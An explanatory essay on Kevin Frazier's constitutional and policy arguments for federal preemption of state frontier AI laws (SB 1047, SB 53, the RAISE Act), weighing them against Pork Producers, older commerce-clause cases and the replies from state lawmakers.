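# Kevin Frazier's case for federal preemption of state frontier AI laws

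## State frontier AI laws, federal preemption and Kevin Frazier

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and lawmakers usually define it by the computing power used to train it. In the United States, the states and the federal government dispute who may regulate the training and release of these models. California and New York have each enacted a frontier AI law. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), called the result a state-led approach in the absence of federal legislation.

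Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, wants Congress to take over the regulation of frontier AI development, which includes training and releasing models. He would let states govern how AI is used within their borders, for instance in schools or police departments. Defenders of state authority answer that Congress has had the chance to act and has not done so.

### How a state law loses its force

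Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption, and it is express when Congress states in the statute that it displaces state law. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, point to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which forbade any state or local rule that had the effect of keeping a company from offering telephone service.

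A federal moratorium bars states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed period. It relies on the Supremacy Clause, so it is technically a kind of preemption, but Congress can pass one without replacing the suspended state rules with federal ones. Frazier and Thierer's best precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from levying discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. Congress made it permanent in 2016. Their other precedent, a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, fits less well because it restrained federal regulators rather than states.

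The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long read that grant as a limit on state laws even where Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, called the dormant commerce clause, a company can challenge a state law in court, and a judge may strike it down. One argument is that the law is extraterritorial, meaning that it governs conduct outside the state's borders, by its terms or in practice.

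Congress may displace a constitutional state law because it prefers a national rule or no rule, but a court may not strike one down for that reason. Someone can therefore favor preemption and still think that California acted within its constitutional powers, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein did in 2024. Frazier has come to make both the policy case for preemption and the constitutional case against state frontier AI laws.

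### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature passed the first of the state measures, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in late August 2024, but it never became law. The final text defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, for more than $10 million, would have counted as a developer with its own duties.

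Those duties started before training. The developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative still in the developer's control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and publish a redacted copy. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

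The bill required developers to assess that risk before release and forbade them to release a model whose risk was unreasonable. From January 1, 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state attorney general could have sued. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast recorded after the veto, Rozenshtein summarized these provisions as a statutory negligence regime that the state could enforce before anyone was harmed. Frazier thought that was a fair reading.

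The shutdown duty drew some of the sharpest criticism. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), warned that nobody would build on a freely downloadable model that its maker might have to switch off. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this by limiting the duty to copies in the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (Kohler and Klaus, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, 2024). He then convened a working group to propose an alternative.

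Senate Bill 53 came out of that group's report. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote this bill too, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. An analysis for the California Assembly described it as "much narrower than its predecessor". It has been in force since January 1, 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties:

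- publish a frontier AI framework, the company's account of how it manages catastrophic risk;
- post a report before making a new frontier model available to others;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents to the state.

The duty to write a detailed framework falls on companies with revenue of $500 million or more, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Annual outside audits were in the July 2025 draft, with a start date of 2030, as another California Assembly analysis records, but they are not among Mayer Brown's four duties. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and, as a California Legislature analysis notes, barred California's own cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Sacramento, in other words, accepted the case against a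 patchwork as far as its own localities were concerned. (Patchwork is the word that advocates of preemption use for many differing laws that one company must obey at once.)

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably before it took effect. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, reviewed the bill on June 3, 2025, while it was pending. That version required a written safety protocol before deployment and an annual audit by an independent third party. It also forbade deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Penalties ran to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The main part of its definition of a frontier model, quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, used the same thresholds as SB 1047, which were more than 10^26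 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs.

Both houses passed the bill that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

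The amended act follows California's closely. Davis Polk summarizes its duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents, with the heaviest obligations on "large frontier developers". The summary does not mention audits. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the December 2025 text includes audit obligations, but it also gives a July 2027 start date that does not appear in the other law-firm notes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also reduced the penalties.

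Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, judged the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful. One difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules under the act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York could move away from California again without passing another statute.

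### Frazier and the argument at Lawfare

Frazier directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law. He is a senior editor at Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, and hosts its AI policy podcast, *Scaling Laws*. He is also a fellow at the Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute, two think tanks that generally favor light regulation. According to Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier* page, he has testified before Congress three times.

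Frazier was earlier a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI and, in 2024, co-director of the Center for Law and AI Risk while he taught at St. Thomas University in Florida. The 2023 titles in his publication list, *Kevin Frazier*, include both a call for mandatory testing, "Avoiding disaster by mandating AI testing" (June), and a warning against overregulation, "How overregulating AI could make the technology more dangerous" (October).

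Others made the case for preemption at Lawfare before Frazier did. On June 17, 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California Assembly, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that states were the wrong level of government to regulate the models themselves. Dean Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and later advised the White House on AI. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could hire the experts it would need, and they feared a patchwork of state laws. They thought the most fundamental problem was that California's legislature could set the trade-off between risk and benefit for the whole country, because most of the leading labs are there, even though most Americans cannot vote in the state.

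Ball and Rozenshtein proposed that Congress bar states from licensing models, setting technical standards for them and, in most cases, making developers liable for what users do. States could still regulate uses such as hiring. The two admitted that the categories overlap and that even a careful statute would preempt some rules on use. They did not insist on a federal safety law in exchange, and thought Congress's reluctance to regulate models might be deliberate.

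Frazier brought Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein together with a critic, David Rubenstein of Washburn University, on a podcast of July 5, 2024 (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism*). Rozenshtein said that he did not think SB 1047 was unconstitutional and that a dormant commerce clause challenge would be hard to win under current precedent. Rubenstein replied that preemption is a political choice that the states' representatives have to vote for. He could imagine a bargain in which Congress both regulated and preempted, but he could not see the public accepting a Congress that declined to regulate and barred the states from doing so.

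Frazier's questions that day mostly supported the bill. He asked Ball whether California was doing the rest of the country a service by guarding against mass casualties. A host's questions are weak evidence of what he believes, and a month later, in Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, he argued the other side, asking why a developer in Iowa should answer to San Francisco. Wiener replied that Congress ought to handle the matter but had failed to, and that it could preempt California at any time. But one remark in July was plainly Frazier's own view. When Rozenshtein said that in a democracy people sometimes just lose the argument, Frazier objected that industry lobbyists had spent so much money that he was not sure the contest had been decided on the merits.

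The podcast of October 4, 2024, is the best record of Frazier's position at the time because he was a guest on it. He thought the vagueness of SB 1047 had made it easy to attack, since nobody knew which tests would show that a developer had taken reasonable care. It bothered him that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had so much influence on the text. He said he did not find a patchwork of state laws helpful and could understand pressure on the states to hold off, but he told the members of Congress who had opposed the bill on those grounds to "prove it" by passing something. He called himself sympathetic to many of the safety arguments and proposed starting with a right for lab employees to warn the public, or an AI safety hotline. He did not call the bill unconstitutional or say whether he would have signed it.

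In 2024, Frazier already disliked a patchwork of state laws but had not yet made the constitutional objection to them. He supported federal control, but he also demanded that Congress act.

Both things had changed by May 9, 2025, when Frazier and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published their essay on the thousand AI bills introduced that year. They now said SB 1047 would have let California dictate AI development across the nation, and called it "constitutionally problematic". They offered Congress a choice between express preemption and a "learning period" moratorium, and Congress took up the moratorium that same month. Federal rules might follow, perhaps minimum transparency standards, but Frazier and Thierer treated their content as less important than taking power from the states at once. In October, Frazier had wanted Congress to earn the states' restraint,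 but by May he was willing to let Congress impose it before earning it.

His June essay on the RAISE Act developed the older worry about vague standards by looking at who would apply them. He argued that attorneys general are short of technical staff and might go after the smallest labs, and that state judges would be the first to decide what "reasonable" protections are. He added that qualified auditors were scarce and that, if several states copied the act, their courts might interpret it differently, leaving each state with its own auditors. This last point was a good argument against the bill he was discussing, but it is much weaker against the laws of 2026, which rely on disclosure and are largely alike.

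Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied in Lawfare that writers he admired, including Frazier and Ball, kept agreeing that AI might cause large-scale disasters and that targeted rules were needed to prevent them, but then opposed each actual bill that did this. Frazier's own words from October 2024 lend the complaint some support. He and Ball have since proposed a scheme for vetting frontier models before release, but it is voluntary.

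After June 2025, Frazier argued increasingly from the Constitution. According to Texas Law's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025), he defended a federal moratorium in the National Law Review on June 30 as consistent with the founders' decision to centralize economic regulation. On September 18, he testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media* lists an op-ed he co-wrote for Law360, "Congress Should Lead On AI Policy, Not The States", published on February 4, 2026. Later in 2026, he named his constitutional claim the obstruction doctrine. It is a rule he draws from older commerce cases, and judges could apply it without waiting for Congress.

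## Does the Constitution reserve frontier AI rules for Washington?

Frazier told a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, 2025, that the founders had already settled who may regulate frontier AI (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*). Each of the three steps in his argument goes back to the founders' decision to abandon the Articles of Confederation, the first national constitution, under which states burdened one another's trade and the central government could do little about it.

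Frazier first argues that the federal government alone has authority over matters that affect the country's economic and political stability, while states have wide discretion over local concerns. In his view, Congress's failure to act on a national matter does not give states permission to act. He counts frontier AI as a national matter because it threatens security and the economy. His main example is that AI has made biological weapons easier to build while defenses have not kept up.

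Frazier also argues that the states are equals under the Constitution, so a state's authority ends at its border, whatever its size. Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the founding, he notes, but had no more right than Delaware to steer national affairs. In his view, a large economy gives a state no such right today.

The last step in Frazier's argument is about consent, since Americans can vote out their own legislators but not another state's. If labs must follow one state's rules on training and release, people in every other state live under those rules too, and they can't escape them by moving. Frazier concludes that developing frontier models is a national undertaking, and that states may regulate how people use the models within their borders.

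Congress could probably take over regulation of frontier AI. Farlow, in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, thinks the commerce clause clearly lets Congress impose a moratorium on state AI laws. Frazier's more contested claim is that the states have no authority even before Congress acts. A grant of power to Congress does not by itself take that power from the states. States usually act first on a new technology, and Congress may later set a national standard, according to the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*.

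Frazier acknowledges some of the disagreement in his footnotes. He cites Mark Rosen for the opposite view on the first step, and Ruth Mason and Michael Knoll for scholars' doubts about the rule against extraterritorial regulation. One case he cites for the equality of the states, *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), was about Congress treating some states differently from others under the Voting Rights Act, not about one state's laws reaching into another.

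The argument from consent is the most appealing of the three, but it would also apply to many other state laws, such as California's emissions rules, which affect people who cannot vote there. Frazier concedes the parallel but answers that AI is distinct because bad state laws could delay access to the greatest driver of human flourishing yet developed. It is hard to see why a product's importance should decide whether a state may regulate it.

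### One training run for the whole country

The second and third steps depend on the factual premise that a lab trains one model for everyone. A training run may last several months and takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, so labs cannot afford fifty of them. Even two would be a billion-dollar undertaking, according to *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, the essay version of Frazier's testimony. Any change a lab makes to satisfy one state therefore ends up in the model everyone else uses.

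Frazier made the same point in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, where he wrote that training "is not a modular process". He and Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* that models are sensitive to small changes in training. They compared such a change to switching sugar for salt in a cookie recipe and warned that the effects on a model's behavior could be lasting.

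Frazier's premise accurately describes the main training run, but a company can also change what users get after that run. The Harvard Law Review essay gives the most direct reply on this point, drawing on *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a 1997 case in which a federal district court struck down a New York law on sexual material online. Frazier's premise held for websites at the time, because publishers could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else and had to change what the whole country saw in order to obey New York.

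According to the essay, technology has since removed the problem. Platforms can now locate users, verify their identity and switch features on or off by state, and AI companies already adapt their products to the laws of different countries. The Supreme Court noted how much the internet had changed in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. But *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so its relevance to interstate commerce is the essay's inference.

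Frazier disagrees. In a December 2025 article in *Governing*, he said that companies lack the resources to tailor their products to every state, according to a summary in the University of Texas School of Law's *Faculty in the Media*. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since the essay is about products and services and Frazier's best point is about training. A company can turn off a feature in New York, but training a separate model for New Yorkers would be expensive. The essay also allows for a challenge where complying with differing state laws is infeasible. Frazier might be able to prove infeasibility if a state told labs how to train their models.

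The enacted laws mostly do not tell labs how to train their models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which lists Illinois as a third state with frontier AI laws, describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A lab can publish a framework or report an incident without changing its model, and doing so in several states mainly adds paperwork.

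These duties could still affect training indirectly. A company that has published a framework has a reason to follow it, and a regulator may hold the company to it. Publicity might also make the company more cautious than it would otherwise be. But the company writes the framework itself and can describe one set of practices for the whole country, so such a duty doesn't require it to build different models for New York and Texas.

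Frazier's premise fits SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act better. A lab might well have changed a model to avoid their bans on unreasonably risky releases, and users everywhere would have noticed. Frazier and Thierer concede that the laws New York and California enacted are more moderate than earlier versions. They suggest that Congress let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, establish similar guidelines, so their objection to the enacted laws is largely that states imposed them.

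They also object to New York and California imposing standards on labs outside their borders. This objection is stronger against New York's law than California's, because most of the leading labs are in California, and so much of what California regulates is the conduct of companies within the state. What those companies do affects the whole country, but a state law can have effects in other states without regulating conduct there.

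### What the Supreme Court decided about pigs

The leading case on out-of-state effects is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, decided in May 2023. California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from pigs confined so tightly that they cannot lie down, stand up or turn around, even if the farm is in another state. California imports almost all the pork it eats, so farmers elsewhere would initially bear most of the cost of compliance.

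Two industry groups sued under the dormant commerce clause. They conceded that the law treated California farmers and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. They also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, an older case under which a court may strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

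All nine justices rejected the first argument, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that many state laws, perhaps most, have the practical effect of controlling behavior elsewhere. In his reading, the precedents the producers cited concerned deliberate discrimination against outsiders. One was *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), in which New York tried to control the price dealers paid for milk in Vermont. In his testimony, Frazier cited *Baldwin* to support his claim that a state's power ends at its border.

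The justices split on *Pike*, and the law survived by five votes to four because the five had different reasons for upholding it.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dormant commerce clause almost automatically bar laws that control commerce in other states? | None | All nine |
| Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
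| Can a court weigh such a burden against the benefits of a law like this one? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose position decided the case, thought the burden was real but that no court could weigh it against Californians' moral objection to cruelty.

Frazier answers that "a pig is a pig". A farmer can raise some animals for California and the rest for everyone else, and all the meat is still pork. He argues that a lab cannot separate its training runs that way. Frazier and Thierer call the farmers' options a key factor in the decision.

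They overstate it. Gorsuch said that producers could separate their operations or leave the California market, but only three other justices joined him on that point about the size of the burden. The Court's unanimous ruling on out-of-state effects did not depend on it. The producers also made an argument much like Frazier's, alleging that the pork market was so interconnected that all or most hog farmers would have to comply, even though some or most of the meat from each pig went to other states. Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues thought this was enough to justify another look under *Pike*, but they still rejected an automatic rule against out-of-state effects.

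The difference between pigs and AI models would help a lab mainly with a *Pike* claim, which remains possible. Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, counts a solid majority of justices willing to apply the *Pike* balancing test to laws that do not discriminate. The Congressional Research Service was more doubtful and expected that future challengers would have to allege discrimination first. Denning's reading fits the votes better. On the 2023 Court, a lab that could show a substantial burden might add Justices Sonia Sotomayor or Elena Kagan to Roberts's group of four. Barrett might join if a court could compare the costs and benefits.

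A lab would still need strong evidence of the burden, and a reporting requirement is unlikely to create one large enough to show. Roberts also distinguished laws with ordinary effects across state lines from laws that force producers to comply even if they do not want to sell in the state that passed them. Frazier describes the RAISE Act as covering developers that operate in New York, so a lab could in principle avoid it by staying out of the state, although few would want to give up that market.

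The Court left two other openings. It did not decide what happens when two states impose conflicting requirements on the same company, as the Congressional Research Service points out. That would be Frazier's strongest case, but it requires an actual conflict, and the California and New York laws are largely alike. The justices also agreed that other parts of the Constitution may limit a state's reach. Gorsuch mentioned the due process and full faith and credit clauses, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh named others. Donald Regan argued in 1987 that any limit on extraterritorial laws must come from outside the dormant commerce clause, and Denning thinks the Court has come to accept that view. Frazier fairly cites Regan's article in support of a limit, but he still has to show where in the Constitution the limit is and how far it extends.

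Most forecasts favored the states after President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Jed Stiglitz of Cornell told Axios (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025) that the dormant commerce clause argument at its core requires a state to favor its own companies over outsiders. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, in the conservative Daily Signal, makes a similar point and notes that state AI laws apply equally to in-state and out-of-state companies. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that the best-known state frontier safety laws would likely survive a dormant commerce clause challenge.

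### The obstruction doctrine

In response, Frazier looked for a rule that does not depend on discrimination or balancing. Frazier (2026) argues in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute on July 28, that the Constitution forbids state laws that obstruct the national interest, not those that merely burden commerce. The doctrine would only remove state laws and would give Congress no new power. Frazier accepts that in some cases there would be no rule at all.

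Frazier builds his argument on *Buck v. Kuykendall*, a 1925 Supreme Court case. Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland on a highway built with federal money. Oregon approved, but Washington State refused him a certificate because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Court struck down Washington's law. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that its main purpose was to prohibit competition, not to make the road safer or protect it from wear. Frazier draws three faults in the law from Brandeis's reasoning and turns each into a test. The state dictated who could use the road rather than how, it judged whether interstate competition was sufficient, which was a federal matter, and it defeated the purpose of Congress's spending on highways.

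Under the first test, a state may not exclude outsiders from a national market. In *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976), Mississippi refused milk from Louisiana because Louisiana had not agreed to accept Mississippi's milk in return. The state found nothing wrong with the milk, and the Court struck down the reciprocity requirement.

The second test bars a state from regulating a subject that needs one national rule. Arizona had limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, so railroads had to break up longer trains and reassemble them around the state's borders. The Court struck the limit down in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), although it accepted that Arizona was pursuing safety and that Congress had declined to set its own limit.

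Finally, a state may not undermine an established federal effort. *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) concerned Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. The Court found the safety benefit illusory and the harm to interstate transport significant. It named no federal statute that the ban violated, and Frazier infers that decades of federal investment in roads were enough.

*Southern Pacific* is the most useful of these cases to Frazier because the Court struck down an Arizona law that applied to every railroad. In *Buck* and *Cottrell*, Washington State and Mississippi had kept competitors out, so those cases fit the Court's current emphasis on protectionism. Gorsuch acknowledged in 2023 that a small number of older cases had struck down laws that seemed genuinely nondiscriminatory. But Sotomayor, in the same case, treated claims without discrimination or a burden on "an artery of commerce" as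 further from the heart of *Pike*. Frazier therefore has to persuade judges that frontier models resemble railroads. He argues that the transport cases were really about national commercial networks, and that the internet and the power grid are their modern equivalents.

He applies the second test to the RAISE Act. As he describes it, the act requires developers to publish safety protocols, answer to a new state office and report certain incidents within 72 hours. He then objects that a developer cannot train models to meet New York's mandates, California's expectations and other states' standards at the same time. But none of the duties he lists sets a standard for training, so the objection does not follow from them. A lab can file a report without rebuilding a model, whereas Arizona's limit changed every long train that entered the state.

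SB 1047 is harder to defend. Frazier says that its shutdown, audit and risk-assessment duties would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it built its models. He says this fails the first test because California would have made compliance a condition of access to its market. But Proposition 12 imposed the same kind of condition on pork farmers, and the Court upheld it. *Cottrell* is also a poor match, because Mississippi had turned away sound milk for reasons unrelated to the milk, while SB 1047's requirements concerned the safety of the model.

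The second test is also hard to limit. Frazier says the line between local and national subjects moves over time, and he uses the test to argue that counties cannot be free to ban data centers, since the country may need them for its security. Five months earlier, he and Thierer had written that Congress should leave local decisions about data center operations to the states. A ban differs from a rule about operations, but a test that makes zoning a national question gives judges little guidance about which subjects remain local.

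The paper has apparently drawn no published reply. Frazier himself raises the most obvious objection, that *Buck* is a dormant commerce clause case, so his doctrine may share whatever weakness *Pork Producers* exposed. He compares the problem to *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' hours, whose reasoning nobody can now rescue by renaming it. He answers that the Court later repudiated the whole theory behind *Lochner*, while *Pork Producers* only questioned whether judges could balance moral preferences against economic costs. He argues that the older principles of market access and national uniformity survived, and that his doctrine also draws on other clauses.

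Frazier is right that the Court did not overrule *Southern Pacific*. But he understates the significance of *Pork Producers*, which also rejected the near-automatic rule against state laws with out-of-state effects. The other clauses offer limited help. Frazier concedes that the privileges and immunities clause, which stops a state from mistreating citizens of other states, is far from reliable for this purpose. Denning notes that it does not protect corporations, so the leading AI companies could not invoke it. The guarantee clause, which promises each state a republican form of government, best fits the argument from consent, but Frazier admits that this theory has appeared mostly in law reviews.

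He acknowledges other weaknesses. In The Regulatory Review, he wrote that the constitutional foundations of the ban on extraterritorial laws "remain unsettled", and that few people accept a ban on every state law with effects outside the state. The Cato paper includes a contrary case, *Bradley v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1933), in which the Court let Ohio keep an interstate trucker off a congested route. Frazier calls that decision a misstep. He says each of his tests rests on a handful of cases and needs far more evidence. In a summary for the Cato Institute, he adds that a handful of cases "does not justify a recalibration of federalism jurisprudence".

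Yet he also concludes in the paper that the three tests are enough to resolve the most pressing constitutional questions about state AI laws. The concession is easier to defend. Frazier has found a real line of cases against state rules that disrupt national networks. A state law that dictated how labs train their models might conflict with those cases, but he has not shown that a duty to publish a safety framework does.

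## Is one national rule better policy than state laws?

Frazier's policy argument does not depend on judges accepting the obstruction doctrine. He and Thierer made most of it in May 2025. By then, lawmakers had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, the vast majority of them in the states. Frazier and Thierer liked some of them, such as bills to study how government agencies use AI. They objected to safety rules for frontier models and to bills against algorithmic discrimination, unfair treatment by automated systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a home. Dozens of states had considered discrimination bills, and Colorado had passed one.

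Frazier and Thierer worried mainly about the cost of compliance. The state bills defined AI differently and used open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk", which would leave companies unsure what each state required. Large companies could cope more easily than startups or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. Frazier and Thierer quoted Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed his state's law. They also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate committee that 50 sets of rules would slow the company down.

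Frazier and Thierer thought Congress had to act quickly because state rules could hold American labs back while competition with China was intensifying, and because legislating before Congress had finished studying AI "may have irreversible consequences". They thought a pause on new rules was safe because consumer protection laws, rules for particular industries and other legal remedies would still cover harms from AI. Frazier wrote in Governing's *Why the Feds — Not the States — Should Take the Lead* that a law on algorithmic pricing, for example, might needlessly duplicate a state's general consumer protection law.

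### The reply from state lawmakers

The most direct reply was *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a joint letter on the New York Senate's website. State senators Kristen Gonzalez of New York and Katie Fry Hester of Maryland signed it, along with legislators from five other states and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes the AI industry.

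Critics' best argument is that Frazier and Thierer offered a false choice between a patchwork of state laws and a coherent federal law, when Congress had not passed such a law and seemed unlikely to. A year later, Congress had still not settled the matter. A bipartisan House plan to preempt state AI laws for three years was only a draft in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

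Frazier and Thierer had partly anticipated this objection, writing that the framers wanted Congress to take the lead on interstate commerce even if that delayed action. But delay is acceptable only if existing law can deal with the dangers in the meantime, so their policy case depends heavily on their claim about general law.

In *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (2025), Kristin O'Donoghue, a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, accepted that differing state laws impose costs, especially on startups. She still preferred those costs to a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them. States can try out policies while Congress deliberates, and Congress can learn from the results. States acted against deepfake pornography, for instance, before Congress took up a bill.

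States have also corrected some of their early choices. Colorado's legislature delayed its discrimination law and New York rewrote the RAISE Act, both before the laws took effect. Yet Frazier and Thierer have reason to worry that early rules will last. California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) recount in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that when Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967, it allowed only California to seek a waiver. Federal pauses can also last. The ban on internet taxes began as a three-year measure and is now permanent.

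Gonzalez and colleagues were less convincing on China. They expected the race to end in a tie because both countries build similar models with similar techniques. They also thought the cost of regulation would barely affect trillion-dollar companies, but that doesn't address the worry about startups. Finally, they said China had caught up despite having more national AI regulation than the United States. This is some evidence that regulation need not stop a country's labs, but we can't learn much from China's national rules about the effect of fifty sets of state rules.

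They also accused Frazier of avoiding the question of states' rights altogether. This was unfair, because he and Thierer had discussed the commerce clause and suggested leaving states some control over local policing and education.

### A thousand bills and three frontier laws

The figure of 1,000 counts introduced bills, and most bills never become law. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Newsom's working group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). That year, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, according to a New York University count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite. Such counts depend on how one defines an AI law, and Gonzalez and her co-signatories put the number of states at 31.

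Most of the 107 laws were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required advertisers to disclose it, and sixteen created bodies to study AI's use and effects. None regulated frontier developers, because the first law in the country to do so was SB 53, from 2025, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*. New York and Illinois have since followed.

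At the September 2025 hearing where Frazier testified, the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, cited about a thousand pieces of legislation and a "patchwork of conflicting State laws" (House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026)). Two laws conflict in the strict sense only if a company cannot obey both, and a company can obey the disclosure duties of both California and New York. For instance, a lab that notifies both states of an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets any longer deadline in California.

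As of June 2025, O'Donoghue knew of no clear case in which a company could not comply with two states' AI laws at once. As an example of friction, she cited Colorado and Utah, whose different disclosure requirements forced companies to run a separate compliance process for each state.

Conflicts could still develop. Fu and Phillips-Robins warned in September 2025 that states might go beyond transparency, citing the RAISE Act's proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. New York instead followed California's disclosure approach. The working group's report had similarly urged states to harmonize their policies while pioneering new ones, to reduce the burden on developers. However, other states don't have to follow California's approach.

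The argument about small firms also applies poorly to the frontier laws, because those laws place their heaviest duties on large developers. Startups have more to fear from laws like Colorado's, which covers both the companies that build decision-making systems and those that use them. In his *Governing* article, Frazier imagined a Texas developer who has to learn different rules to deploy an application in California, Florida and New York.

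But most rules on deploying an application within a state regulate use, and Frazier later told Congress that states may regulate use. If Congress preempted only the frontier laws, his Texas developer would still face nearly all the rules that worried Frazier. The cost argument supports the broad preemption that he and Thierer proposed in May 2025 much better than the division between development and use.

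Neither side measured the costs. Gonzalez and her co-signatories complained that Frazier and Thierer did not estimate them, but gave no figure themselves when they called the costs "relatively modest." The warnings from Polis and Altman are predictions, and Altman's company would have had to follow the rules. O'Donoghue gives no figure for the burden on startups, but her claim that it is relatively heavier for them is plausible, because a small company has fewer sales over which to spread its legal bills.

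### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Frazier and Thierer's proposed moratorium raises the separate question of whether Congress should remove state rules before writing its own. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress handled new technologies over the past century. It usually preempted state laws to keep them from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for everyone, or to make use of federal expertise. In most cases it also supplied a federal rule.

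Frazier and Thierer rely on the Telecommunications Act and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, among others. In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI adds the Airline Deregulation Act, which is perhaps a better example of Congress deciding that a market needed less regulation from anyone. The table lists these three laws alongside two food-labeling laws that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe.

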